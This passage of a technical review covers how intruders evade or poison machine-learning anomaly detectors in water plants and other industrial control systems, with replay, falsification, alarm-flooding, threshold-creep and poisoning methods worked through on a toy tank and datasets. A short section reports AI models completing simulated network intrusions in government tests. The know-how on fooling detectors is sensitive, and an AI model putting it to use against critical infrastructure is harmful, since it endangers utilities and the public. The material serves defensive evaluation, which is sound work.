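| Holds one substation and taps the traffic to SCADA | All sensors | That substation's sensors |
| Holds one substation only | That substation's sensors | That substation's sensors |

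An attacker who controls the SCADA system needs to know almost nothing about the detector. The attacker can replay a whole day of old sensor readings, which agree with one another because they were all accurate when recorded.

An attacker who controls only one substation has a harder task, because his false readings must agree with true ones that he can't change and perhaps can't see. Suppose he drains the toy tank through a large pipe and replays yesterday's steady level, while a flow meter at the next station still shows the high flow. The detector can flag the contradiction between the two stations. On BATADAL, replaying only some of the readings often set off more alarms than concealing nothing.

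The attacker's physical reach is also smaller. Cary and Cebul point out that false data sent to one PLC can damage only the equipment that PLC controls. Attacking through many PLCs would take coordination, and the extra traffic between machines could reveal the attacker.

### From a recorded dataset to a running plant

Researchers usually test ways of concealing an attack by editing recorded data. Their programs can look ahead in the data, go back and take as long as they need. *On Practical Realization of Evasion Attacks for Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Murillo and colleagues, 2024) examines whether an intruder could carry out nine published types of attack in a running plant, and reports obstacles to five of them.

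Some of the attacks require the attacker to know future readings or change stored ones. Suppose the tank's detector predicts each level from the previous ten. An attack by Jia and colleagues makes a false reading match its prediction by altering the ten readings before it. But those ten are already in the historian by the time the false reading is due. The attacker would have to change the stored values, which leaves the historian inconsistent, or know the tank's level ten minutes ahead. A method by Zizzo and colleagues starts falsifying readings before the physical attack begins, so it needs an accurate model of how the plant will respond to the attack.

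Others require the attacker to **collect attack data unnoticed**, because he trains a substitute for the detector on records of both normal operation and attacks. He has to carry out an attack to record it, and the detector would probably flag it. Predicting the readings instead would be hard, since models fitted to normal data are unlikely to be accurate outside normal conditions.

The four types of attack that passed were simple replay and three earlier methods from Erba's own research. Erba, Murillo and colleagues applied their standard somewhat unevenly. They call it impractical for an attacker to know a plant's exact physical relations, but see no particular difficulty with methods that require full knowledge of the detector, which could be just as hard to get. Their objections to the other five types still hold. Three need readings that have not yet arrived or that the historian has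 already stored, and the other two need records of attacks, which an intruder can hardly collect unnoticed.

They then ran 25 concealment attacks against an autoencoder in an emulation of the BATADAL town network that combined a simulated water system with realistic network traffic. The attacker tried to hide effects such as a draining or overflowing tank.

In one form of replay, the attacker replaced only the sensor value inside each message. In another, the attacker recorded whole network packets and sent them again. Both worked as planned for a single sensor. Replaying packets for several sensors at once caused errors in the software that handled the messages. Some readings stuck at an old value while others replayed correctly, so the SCADA system received a false pattern that the attacker had not intended.

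The error happened to help the attacker. During one tank overflow, the detector's recall was 0.25 without concealment, 0.32 when the attacker replayed values, and 0.05 when he replayed packets and some readings stuck. In all four attacks where the error occurred, recall was lower than with the corresponding value replay, though in two of them by only 0.03. An attacker could hardly have counted on this, because the error arose in one software library and real controllers may respond to repeated packets differently.

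Even before the attacker hid anything, recall depended on how he caused the damage. It was 0.86 when he drained a tank by switching off its pumps directly, but 1.00 when he drained it by sending the PLC a false high level, because the false level itself went out of range.

The emulation gave the attacker an advantage he would not have in a real plant. When Erba, Murillo and colleagues tested the learned concealment method, they made the simulation pause until the attacker had received and altered all the messages he needed. The 2020 study by Erba and colleagues ran the method against a detector on the physical WADI testbed, where it easily kept up with readings that came every ten seconds, but the researchers only simulated the falsification of the values. Neither experiment shows the learned method falsifying live network traffic on time.

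### Whether an attacker can query the detector

Many black-box attacks on image classifiers depend on repeated queries, in which the attacker submits an altered picture, notes the answer and adjusts the picture. In a plant, each failed query could set off the alarm, so Erba and colleagues assume that the attacker can't query the detector at all. Ghosh and colleagues assume that the attacker can find out whether given data raise an alert, either by sending test data or by watching passively. They consider this attacker realistic because he doesn't know the type of model or how it prepares the data.

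Suppose the toy tank's detector tolerates a false level up to some limit between 0 and 64 centimetres, and an attacker wants to find that limit to within 1 centimetre by querying the detector. If he halves the interval each time, he needs six queries, and about three of them will raise an alarm. Three alarms in one afternoon would bring someone to investigate in a plant where alarms are rare. Operators who see a dozen false alarms a day might dismiss them, so the argument against queries is weakest where the detector is already unreliable.

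An attacker who only watches is safer but learns less. The plant runs normally most of the time, so he mostly learns that normal data raise no alarm.

Time also limits the query-based attack in *FEVA-ICS*, which submits several versions of the same batch of readings and keeps the one that causes the most errors. A batch might cover two minutes, and a live detector receives those two minutes only once, so to try several versions the attacker would need a private copy, perhaps stolen from the operator or bought from the vendor. The assumption of Erba and colleagues is more convincing for an attack on a single detector in a live plant. The assumption of Ghosh and colleagues suits a vendor who wants to test a product before an attacker gets a copy.

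Blocking queries to a detector would not make it safe, because the black-box method of Erba and colleagues needs only records of normal operation and a way to alter readings.

### AI and knowledge of the process

Besides hiding the attack, an intruder who wants to cause a particular kind of damage must know what the plant does, which devices control it and which safety equipment could prevent the damage. Industry calls this knowledge "process comprehension". Cary and Cebul report that attackers have spent as long as seven months inside a network before striking, and still made mistakes. In 2017, malicious code at an oil and gas plant in Saudi Arabia contained an error that made the safety system shut the plant down, which exposed the intrusion before it did any physical damage.

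Machine learning might shorten this work. Cary and Cebul describe an experiment in which researchers trained models of a water treatment testbed on the historian's data alone. A search program then found 27 combinations of settings that made a simulated tank overflow, and in further tests the attacks also worked on the testbed. The testbed had no independent mechanical safeguards, such as the toy tank's float switch, which might have prevented the damage.

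Cary and Cebul concluded that such models would make good attackers better without helping less skilled ones. An attacker would still have to steal the data, place code in the right parts of the network and deal with obscure industrial protocols. When they wrote this in 2020, no AI system could do that kind of work by itself.

Test results published in May 2026 suggest that a general-purpose AI model can now complete some of the steps for which Cary and Cebul thought an expert necessary. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to solve a range named Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI's ranges at that time were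 small and undefended, and the model already had access when it started. The result does not show that a model can work out how an unfamiliar plant operates or deceive a detector that monitors the process.

A more recent test involved office networks, through which intruders often reach industrial ones. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

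AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were there to respond, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so Cary and Cebul's view that less skilled attackers gain little has still not been tested directly.

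## How detectors perform when sensor readings are falsified

A learned detector scores best on recorded attacks. The autoencoder that Erba and colleagues tested had a recall of 0.68 on WADI and 0.60 on BATADAL with unfalsified readings. They then hid the same physical attacks behind false readings and measured recall again.

### Replayed and learned readings

The study compares three ways of falsifying sensor readings. The first replays readings from the same time of day a few days earlier. In the second, a white-box attacker searches for values that the detector accepts. In the third, a black-box attacker uses a trained network. The table gives the detector's recall for each.

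| Dataset | Sensors falsified | Replay | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WADI (0.68 with nothing hidden) | All 82 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| | 80 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| | 30 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| | 4 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| | One PLC's | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| BATADAL (0.60 with nothing hidden) | All 43 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| | 25 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| | 4 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
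| | One PLC's | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

An attacker who controls every sensor doesn't need machine learning, because replaying earlier readings from all of them hides nearly everything. Replaying only some sensors can make an attack easier to detect. When the attacker replayed 25 of the 43 BATADAL sensors, the detector's recall was 0.94, compared with 0.60 without any replay.

Replayed readings can contradict the true readings of related sensors, and a rough count of the possible contradictions explains why replay does worst in the middle of the range. If the attacker replays *k* of *n* sensors, the number of pairs with one old and one true reading is

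$$k\,(n-k)$$

In BATADAL, an attacker who replays 40 sensors creates 120 pairs of one replayed and one unaltered sensor. Replaying 25 sensors creates 450 such pairs, and replaying 4 creates 156. Many of these pairs have no physical connection, but the total is largest when the attacker replays about half the sensors.

Erba and colleagues conclude that replay increases recall unless the attacker controls about 95% of the sensors. This is a fair summary of the results on BATADAL but less so on WADI, where replaying 70 of the 82 sensors (85%) lowered recall to 0.55 and replaying only four lowered it to 0.44. Even on BATADAL, replaying all the sensors of a single PLC cut recall to 0.36. Those sensors often measure the same pump or tank, so their old readings probably still agree with one another. Partial replay does not reliably evade detection, but a utility should not assume it will fail.

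The study's most striking figure, the white-box attacker's 0.12 with 4 of 82 sensors, comes from conditions that heavily favor the attacker, who knows everything about the detector. The researchers also chose the four sensors separately for each physical attack, after seeing which ones an unrestricted attacker changed most often. The single-PLC result, also 0.12 for the white-box attacker, is more realistic, but the 82 sensors belong to only two stages of the testbed, so one PLC probably covers dozens of them.

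The black-box attacker was less effective. With one PLC, he reduced recall to 0.36 on WADI and 0.34 on BATADAL. When he could read only that PLC's sensors, he reduced it to 0.45 and 0.39. On BATADAL, he did barely better than simple replay.

Falsifying more sensors did not always help the attacker. On WADI, the detector's recall was 0.27 when he falsified four sensors and 0.31 when he falsified all of them. The attacker's neural network imitates normal operation imperfectly, so each extra sensor reading it rewrites may add an error.

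Because recall is measured per reading, a score of 0.12 could mean that the detector caught one or two of WADI's fifteen attacks in full, or that it raised a short alarm during every one.

In a trial on the physical WADI testbed, researchers manipulated the equipment in five ways. The detector noticed four of these manipulations when nobody hid them, but none when either the white-box or the black-box attacker falsified sensor readings to hide them. Both attackers could falsify all the sensors, so the trial doesn't show what an intruder at one station could achieve.

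The two attackers also produced different reconstruction errors in one WADI attack that the researchers plotted. The white-box attacker kept the error just below the alarm threshold, because his search stops as soon as the detector accepts the values. The black-box attacker's error fell almost to zero. Lowering the threshold without the attacker's knowledge might therefore expose a white-box attacker, but would do little against a black-box one.

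### Flat lines, noise and what a detector has learned

These attackers worked to make their false readings plausible. Erba and Tippenhauer asked whether cruder readings would also fool a detector. Their attacker doesn't know the plant's physics or the detector's threshold, and prepares the false readings in advance from recordings of normal operation. The attacker may report each sensor's average as a constant, send random noise with the sensor's usual mean and spread, or replay old data.

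A constant reading and a noise signal violate different relations. The constant reading never jumps, but it does not respond when a pump starts. The noise has the right average and spread, but it moves up and down in a way that no tank level could. An operator looking at a graph would notice either at once. A detector that accepts one of these signals has not learned the relation it violates.

The researchers tested four published detectors. The table gives the recall of each when the attacker could falsify all of its inputs.

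| Detector | Test data | Nothing hidden | Constant | Noise | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASAD | One SWaT level sensor | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Rules mined from records | BATADAL | 0.47 | 0.0005 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Autoregressive model with cumulative sum | One BATADAL pressure sensor | 0.28 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.005 |
| Support vector machine | Three sensors, simulated SWaT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

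PASAD, which learns a signal's regular rhythm, failed against all three. It measures how far recent readings are from the centre of the normal data, and both the constant and the noise stay close to it. It had evidently learned which values are usual, but not how the level moves from one value to the next.

An autoregressive model predicts a sensor's next value from its own past values. In the toy tank, a simple version might assume that the level will change as much in the next minute as it did in the last. If an intruder freezes the reading at 3 metres while the tank fills, the model predicts 3.01 and is wrong by 1 centimetre. From the next minute on, it predicts no change, so its residual is zero. With the allowance of 0.5 centimetres used earlier, the cumulative sum reaches 0.5, drops back to zero and never comes near the threshold of 3. The same test raised an alarm in the seventh minute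 when the predictions came from the tank's equation, which also takes account of the pump.

Noise with the sensor's full spread was too erratic to evade this model and slightly increased its recall. But when the researchers reduced the spread, the noise mostly escaped detection too.

Many of the mined rules apply only after some event. For example, the toy tank's rule about rising levels applies only once the pump has run for five minutes. If an attacker reports the pump as off throughout, the detector never checks the level. Similarly, the constant data on BATADAL contained no events, and recall fell almost to zero. The detector also accepted actuator states that had never occurred in the training data, because no rule covered them. A separate list of permitted states would catch them.

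These rules also failed in cases where the autoencoder had done well. An attacker who controlled only 4 of the 43 sensors reduced recall to about 0.01 by sending either constant or replayed readings, even though the rules were meant to capture relations between sensors.

The support vector machine was the only detector to withstand constant signals and noise. It receives readings from three sensors and their readings 100 time steps later, so it can check how the sensors relate to one another and how their readings change. It failed when the attacker replayed readings from all three sensors, because those readings were genuine when recorded, but recall was still 0.77 when the attacker replayed only two.

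To find out where this resistance came from, the researchers removed parts of the input and retrained the model. When they removed the later readings, a constant signal cut recall from 0.99 to 0. When they kept only one sensor at two moments, all three signals succeeded. A version with all the inputs, trained only on normal data, was as resistant as the original, so the resistance did not come from examples of attacks in the training data. To resist the signals, the detector needed readings from several sensors and from more than one moment.

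The comparison is not entirely fair to the detectors that failed. Erba and Tippenhauer had to rebuild two of them from published descriptions, and could not reproduce the original results of the mined rules on SWaT or WADI. They read PASAD's threshold off a graph. The autoregressive detector was weak from the start, with a recall of 0.28. Better tuning might have helped against noise, but would hardly have helped against a constant signal, because a model that uses only one sensor's past can predict such a signal almost perfectly. The successful detector was tested on only three simulated sensors, and nobody in this study designed an attack specifically against it.

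A utility can easily repeat the test by replacing some of the readings in its own records with their averages. If a detector raises no alarm, it has not learned that water levels respond to pumps, even if it scores well on recorded attacks.

### Fourteen detectors and two kinds of error

Ghosh and colleagues published a broader benchmark in June 2026, covering 14 detectors trained on SWaT or BATADAL. In its main attack, the attacker queries the detector and may shift each sensor's reading by about 1% of its range, which is 5 centimetres for a level sensor in a 5-metre tank.

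Several detectors failed completely. A random forest's accuracy fell from 0.985 to 0, and a convolutional network's fell from 0.997 to 0.

An accuracy of 0 looks suspicious, because only about 12% of the SWaT readings belong to attacks and a detector that never raised an alarm would still score 0.88. To score 0, a detector must miss every attack and flag every normal reading. This is possible because the benchmark manipulates both kinds of data, to make attack readings look normal and normal readings look like attacks, and counts both kinds of error. The random forest lost 98.5 percentage points of accuracy, about 87 of them from false alarms.

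An intruder who only wants to hide an attack has no reason to touch the normal readings, and for him recall is the relevant score. One who wants to overwhelm the operators cares about the share of normal readings that the detector flags. The published table does not list that share, but it follows from the other figures. If *A* is the accuracy, *R* the recall and *p* the share of attack readings, the false-alarm rate is

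$$1-\frac{A-pR}{1-p}$$

The next table applies this to six of the SWaT detectors, before and after manipulation.

| Detector | Accuracy | Recall | Normal readings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.985 → 0 | 0.978 → 0 | 1% → 100% |
| Convolutional network | 0.997 → 0 | 0.991 → 0 | 0.2% → 100% |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.960 → 0.124 | 0.689 → 0 | 0.3% → 86% |
| Naive Bayes classifier | 0.844 → 0.502 | 0.850 → 0 | 16% → 43% |
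| Network with smoothing filter | 0.978 → 0.674 | 0.854 → 0.985 | 0.5% → 37% |
| Support vector machine | 0.960 → 0.121 | 0.851 → 1 | 3% → 100% |

Ghosh and colleagues single out the last two detectors as having kept some robustness, but that is misleading for the support vector machine, which flagged every reading as an attack. Its recall was therefore 1, but its precision was only 0.121, the share of attack readings in the data. The falsified readings failed to conceal attacks but succeeded in flooding the operators with alarms. The researchers suggest that overfitting may have made this model less responsive to small changes, but it responded very strongly, going from flagging 3% of normal readings to flagging all of them.

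The network with the smoothing filter performed better. It caught more attack readings than before, and its false alarm rate rose to 37% instead of 100%. That rate would still be intolerable in a control room, because the alarm would be on for nearly nine hours if the attacker kept up the manipulation all day.

It is also unclear whether the filter would protect plants in general. It smooths the data over 101 readings, while the attack processes the data in batches of 60, so the filter blends shifts that may point in different directions. A smoothing filter removes rapid changes but lets a steady offset through. Some of the network's resistance may therefore come from the benchmark's batch length.

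Ten of the fourteen detectors, including one of the two that the researchers had hardened with adversarial training, missed practically every attack reading when the attacker manipulated it to avoid detection. The random forest kept a recall between 0.71 and 0.79 when the attacker developed the manipulation on a substitute model instead of querying the detector. Letting the attacker change the attack readings a hundred times as much did not conceal them better, perhaps because large changes look abnormal.

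The results on BATADAL are less informative because the four detectors trained on it were poor even on clean data. Their accuracy ranged from 0.67 to 0.78, while a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 0.90. One decision tree flagged about 30% of normal readings before any were manipulated.

### Alarm flooding

Attackers can flood a detector with alarms more easily than they can hide from it. To conceal a draining tank, false readings must satisfy every relation the detector checks, but violating any one of them sets off an alarm. The attackers in the replay experiments set off alarms without intending to.

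Whether flooding operators with alarms helps an intruder depends on how they react. The benchmark counts an alarm on manipulated normal data as false, even though somebody is falsifying that data. An operator who compared the reported level with a gauge on the side of the tank could discover the intrusion if the gauge was precise enough to show a difference of 5 centimetres. Otherwise, she would find the tank working normally and might well blame the detector.

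She might then make the detector less sensitive. In the toy tank, raising the cumulative sum's threshold from 3 to 6 would delay the alarm for a frozen level sensor from the seventh minute to the thirteenth. If she switched the alarm off or stopped answering it, the intruder would no longer need to hide anything.

None of the three studies tested how operators respond to the alarms. The false-alarm rates therefore measure how much an attacker can disturb the detector, but not how long operators would tolerate false alarms before they stopped paying attention.

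### When an attack on one detector works on another

False readings designed to fool one detector may also fool another, an effect researchers call transfer. Ghosh and colleagues tested for this on four pairs of detectors, using false readings generated by their query-based attack and by the fast gradient sign method.

| Readings designed against | Tested on | Query-based | Gradient-based |
|---|---|---|---|
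| Recurrent network | Random forest | 90% | 51% |
| Decision tree (BATADAL) | Nearest-neighbour detector | 96% | 90% |
| Nearest-neighbour detector | Decision tree (BATADAL) | 74% | 67% |
| Decision tree (SWaT) | Convolutional network | 12% | 12% |

The percentages are the share of manipulated readings that also succeeded against the second detector. Very different types of model shared weaknesses, so an attacker may not need to know which type a plant uses.

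In the pair with the low rate, the decision tree processes windows of four readings, while the convolutional network processes one moment at a time. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that attacks stop transferring when two detectors handle time differently. This is plausible because a false signal designed so that its average and spread over four readings look normal may still contain individual readings that look wrong.

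The result may have another explanation. Both attacks produced an error rate of exactly 0.1214, which is again the share of attack readings in the data, and the paper doesn't explain the match. The convolutional network would have had this error rate if it had classified every manipulated reading as normal. In that case, flooding would have failed, but concealment would have worked perfectly. The result is therefore weak evidence that a different time window protects a plant.

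Results from Erba and colleagues also count against relying on it. They tested their black-box falsification on two more detectors for BATADAL, a recurrent network that receives eight successive readings and a convolutional network that receives two. Recall fell from 0.63 to 0.12 on the recurrent network and from 0.67 to 0.18 on the convolutional one. When the attacker controlled only four sensors, recall fell less, to 0.38 and 0.50.

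This attacker imitated the plant's normal behaviour instead of designing readings to fool a particular detector. Falsified readings that imitate the plant well have a good chance of evading any detector trained on the same sensors, while those that exploit a peculiarity of one model, such as the way it summarises four readings, may fail against a model that lacks it.

A second detector adds most when it checks a sensor that the intruder cannot reach, and much less when it merely has a different design. In the toy tank, one detector compares the reported water level with its value three minutes earlier, and another compares it with a pressure sensor at the bottom of the tank. An intruder drains the tank while reporting a level that rises and falls at the usual pace. The first detector accepts these readings, and comparing them over a longer period would make little difference. The other detects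 the attack because the pressure matches 2 metres of water while the reported level is 3 metres, unless the intruder can also falsify the pressure sensor.

### A comparison with network traffic

Most of this research uses the water datasets, which leaves open whether detectors elsewhere fail in the same way. Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested classifiers that label network traffic as benign or as one of several types of attack. Their 1.2 million records come from a network of internet-connected devices rather than an industrial plant. Each record summarises one connection, with measurements such as the number of packets and the time between them.

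A random forest's accuracy fell from 99.98% on clean data to about 27% when researchers used the fast gradient sign method to change each feature by one hundredth of its standard deviation. It would have scored roughly the same by calling all traffic benign. A neural network kept an accuracy of 95.5%. (The paper calls it convolutional, although its layers are fully connected.) The network also had the harder test, because the attacker knew its parameters, while the forest faced only examples designed against the network.

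Raj and colleagues attribute the difference to how decision trees divide the data. If a tree splits connections at 100 packets a second, changing a value from 100.1 to 99.9 sends the record down another branch. A neural network's score usually changes more gradually. The choice of features may also have contributed, because they included the time of each connection, and in a recorded dataset each attack happens at a particular time. A forest could have learned when the attacks took place instead of what they looked like, and a slight shift in the timestamps would then be enough to make it misclassify records.

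As in the water plants, performance collapsed despite a nearly perfect score on clean data. Neural networks had no advantage over forests here, since the scores of both the convolutional network and the forest fell to 0 in the benchmark of Ghosh and colleagues. The damage also varied with the type of attack, with F1 falling by up to 78% for reconnaissance, in which an intruder explores the network, but by only 0.04% for password guessing.

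These figures come from altering records of traffic, not the traffic itself. An intruder can delay or lengthen packets but cannot set thirty statistics independently, and some of the altered records may not match any connection a real network could carry.

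## Poisoned training data and retraining

Unlike evasion, poisoning changes what a detector learns. Attackers get repeated chances to poison a detector because it soon loses accuracy and has to be retrained. Pumps wear, people use more water in summer, and utilities replace old valves with new models. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that some chemical readings in the SWaT plant shifted by up to 18 times their normal spread between the attack-free recording and the one with attacks. The researchers attribute this shift to used-up reagents and dirty probes, not the attackers. Their detector's F1 was 0.27 when they included these readings and made a scaling error. With the readings removed and the error corrected, it was 0.76.

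Operators deal with this drift by retraining the detector on recent data. Retraining teaches the detector to accept a worn pump's readings as normal, but it can also teach the detector to accept an intruder's false readings.

### A threshold that creeps upward

Suppose engineers reset the toy tank's alarm threshold every month to 1.2 times the largest residual from the past month that raised no alarm. The extra 20% keeps a slightly unusual month from causing false alarms. The largest ordinary residual is 0.5 centimetres, so the threshold starts at 0.6. An intruder who controls the level sensor makes a few readings each month wrong by 95% of the current threshold. These readings raise no alarm, so they set the next threshold, and each retraining multiplies it by 1.2 × 0.95, or 1.14.

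| Retrainings so far | Threshold (cm) | Intruder's largest error (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 1.01 | |

A level sensor that freezes while the pump runs produces a residual of 1 centimetre a minute. Before the first retraining, a residual of that size would have raised an alarm at once, but after four retrainings it raises none.

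The safety margin of 1.2 makes this possible. Without it, a month's data could never raise the threshold, but the threshold also couldn't adapt as the plant ages. Using the 99.5th percentile instead of the largest residual makes the attack harder, because to move the percentile the intruder has to falsify more than 0.5% of the readings, or about 3.6 hours of data a month.

### Poisoning through one sensor

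A neural network has thousands of parameters instead of one threshold, so it is less obvious how an intruder would steer it. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, tested this on autoencoders that engineers retrain during operation. Their attacker wants a particular false signal, such as a low level reading from a full tank, to pass unnoticed later. He looks for poison *D*ₚ that solves

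$$\min_{D_p}\ L(X_a, w^*) \quad \text{where} \quad w^* = \arg\min_w\ L(D \cup D_p,\, w)$$

Here *D* is the genuine training data, *X*ₐ the planned attack, *w* the network's parameters and *L* the reconstruction error. The right-hand side is the defender's ordinary training, which the attacker influences only through the data he adds.

The attacker must keep the poisoned data below the alarm threshold, because the detector discards any data that raise an alarm. He must also ensure that the retrained detector raises no alarms on normal data, because a sudden run of false alarms would prompt somebody to investigate.

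The attacker controls a single sensor, which sends the same false value to the PLC and the detector. He has far less access than the attackers who rewrote the data on its way to SCADA, but he knows the detector's design completely.

The researchers compared two ways of computing the poison. The simpler method moves the false signal in steps from normal towards the planned attack. The more elaborate one uses gradients to work out how each change would alter the trained network. On artificial wave-shaped signals, the gradient method could hide a false signal that was off by up to 90% of the normal range if the false value stayed within that range, and up to 40% if it went outside.

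Hiding such a signal often took a lot of poisoned data. One setting required 85 poisoned samples, each covering two full cycles of the signal, while the original training data covered only 20 cycles. The toy tank takes 400 minutes to fill and empty, so delivering the same number of samples there would take about 47 days.

The recorded plant data needed less. This table shows the simple method's results for detectors that process short and long sequences of readings.

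| Data | 2 readings | 30 readings |
|---|---|---|
| SWaT, 7 attacks | All 7 hidden, with 1 to 11 samples | 6 hidden, with 5 to 39 samples |
| BATADAL, 1 type of attack | Hidden, with 1 sample | Hidden, with 8 samples |
| WADI, 1 attack | Hidden, with 1 sample | Not hidden |

With the longer sequence, the gradient method succeeded on WADI using 32 samples but hid only four of the seven SWaT attacks. The detectors were also small, each monitoring only the three or four signals most closely connected to the attack, while SWaT has 51. A detector that compares the false reading with many more sensors might be harder to poison, though the study did not test that.

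Recorded data also cannot show how a real controller would react to a false reading. The team therefore repeated the experiment on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that control engineers have long used as a benchmark. Each injection of poisoned data disturbed the simulated plant, and the controllers' corrections changed the readings of other sensors, where the detector could detect them. Whether the same false value shut the plant down depended on when it was injected.

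The simple method still hid all four attacks that the team tried, using 4 to 11 poisoned samples for each. The detector raised between 73 and 349 alerts per attack without poisoning, but with poisoning it raised none for three of the attacks and 71 for the fourth. Those 71 alerts all came just before the plant shut down, too late to help an operator.

To achieve these results, the researchers had to train extra models to predict how the plant would respond. One attack used more than 19,000 simulated cases. An intruder cannot practice by causing thousands of shutdowns in a real plant, so he would need an accurate simulator of that plant. The gradient method was too erratic to use in the simulation.

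### Poison made for a different detector

An attacker who does not know the detector has to develop the poison on a substitute. When the substitute differed from the detector only in its training algorithm, much of the poison still worked. Kravchik and colleagues report success rates of 40% and 28% for two alternative algorithms, but their results table suggests higher rates. Of the 16 settings in which the poison worked on the original detector, it also worked on the retrained alternatives in 13 (81%) and 9 (56%), respectively.

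Poisoned training data designed for an autoencoder never hid an attack from a convolutional network in any of 70 combinations of settings. But it shrank the convolutional network's residuals about as much as the autoencoder's, which weakened the convolutional network even though it still detected the attacks.

The team also measured three defences, including a lower alarm threshold and longer sequences. Lowering the threshold forces the attacker to take smaller steps, and on SWaT the team could cut it to a quarter of its usual value without causing false alarms. Longer sequences also help, and the average F1 on SWaT fell only from 0.846 with single readings to 0.828 with 30.

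The third defence runs a short-sequence and a long-sequence detector together and raises an alarm if either one does. To hide a false signal that was off by half the normal range, an attacker needed 8 poisoned samples against the short-sequence detector, 5 against the long-sequence one and 62 against the pair. That comparison used only artificial signals and the simple method. All three defences slow poisoning but don't rule it out, so they are most useful to a utility that checks its detector before the poisoning succeeds.

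### Attack data among the normal records

Training data can also be poisoned after it leaves the sensors. Somebody may tamper with the historian, or an engineer may export a week of "normal" data without noticing that it includes an attack. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) trained 11 detectors on SWaT data contaminated in three ways. They added attack readings chosen at random, added the attack readings closest to the plant's average state, or put random noise into some normal readings. The contamination amounted to between 1% and 10% of the clean training data.

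| Detector | What it measures | Clean F1 | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent autoencoder | Error in reproducing 30 successive readings | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | Sparseness compared with nearby readings | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detector | Spread of directions to other readings | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reproducing one moment | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Nearest-neighbour detector | Distance to the fifth-closest training reading | 0.848 | 0.648 |
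| One-class support vector machine | Position relative to a boundary around normal data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Error after a linear compression | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Histogram detector | Rarity of each sensor's value by itself | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| Cluster-based detector | Distance from the main groups of readings | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | Ease of separating the reading by random splits | 0.733 | 0.000 |
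| Robust covariance detector | Distance from the centre, allowing for correlation | 0.726 | 0.126 |

Of the five detectors that scored best on clean data, four had the largest drops in score. At their worst, three of those four scored between 0.20 and 0.22. A program that flagged every reading would have scored 0.22, because attacks made up 12% of the test data.

A little contamination is enough to mislead the nearest-neighbour detector because it treats a reading as normal if five training readings lie close to it. An attack that holds a valve open for ten minutes produces hundreds of nearly identical readings, so a handful of them in the training data can make the detector treat the whole attack as normal. PCA is less affected because it summarises all the training data with a few directions of variation, which a small share of odd readings hardly changes.

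The test probably exaggerates the damage. For most of the detectors, Ozbek and colleagues split the readings at random, so one second of an attack could end up in the training data and the next in the test data. The contaminated detectors had therefore often trained on near-copies of the attacks they later missed, and an attack absent from the training data might still stand out. The test was mild in another respect, because the researchers always set the alarm threshold on clean data, which a utility with a compromised historian may not have.

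Random noise had almost no effect on any detector. This does not show that the detectors would withstand deliberate falsification of a sensor, because random errors largely cancel out, while a poisoner pushes the readings in one direction. The study also did not test poison designed against a particular detector. Earlier work by Rubinstein and colleagues, which the study cites, showed that such poison can distort even PCA. The results therefore support using PCA and the support vector machine as a precaution against careless record-keeping, but are weaker evidence that they would withstand a skilled attacker.

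### Flipped labels

Attackers can also target a supervised classifier's training labels. In *Adversarial Attacks on Supervised Energy-Based Anomaly Detection in Clean Water Systems*, Moradpoor, Abah and colleagues (2025) reversed up to 70% of the labels in data from a simulated water-chlorination plant. They measured the effect by the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen normal event. Guessing yields an AUC of 0.5.

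| Classifier | True labels | Labels flipped at random | Labels far from the boundary flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.755 | 0.490 | 0.655 |
| Support vector machine | 0.802 | 0.493 | 0.653 |

Moradpoor and colleagues expected targeted label flipping to do more harm than random flipping, especially when they flipped few labels, but random flipping did more harm in these results. They also report that logistic regression missed 12 attacks before label flipping and 11,993 after it, which they describe as every attack in the test. But the test data contained 12,007 attacks and 11,993 normal events, so they may have swapped the two classes in the count.

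Mislabelling a few records at random usually does a classifier little harm, because correctly labelled records of the same kind far outnumber them. If half the labels are wrong, the classifier can learn nothing from them. A detector trained only on normal data lacks this protection, because its training set has no records labelled as attacks to counteract an attack reading that slips in. On SWaT, attack readings making up 1% of the training data were enough to ruin several of the detectors.

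### Detectors that several sites train together

A single plant has few attacks and a narrow range of conditions to learn from, so several plants may use federated learning to train a shared detector. A central server sends out the current model, each plant trains it on its own records and returns an update (the changes to the model's parameters), and the server combines the updates and repeats the cycle. This keeps each plant's records private, but it also prevents the server from inspecting the data behind an update.

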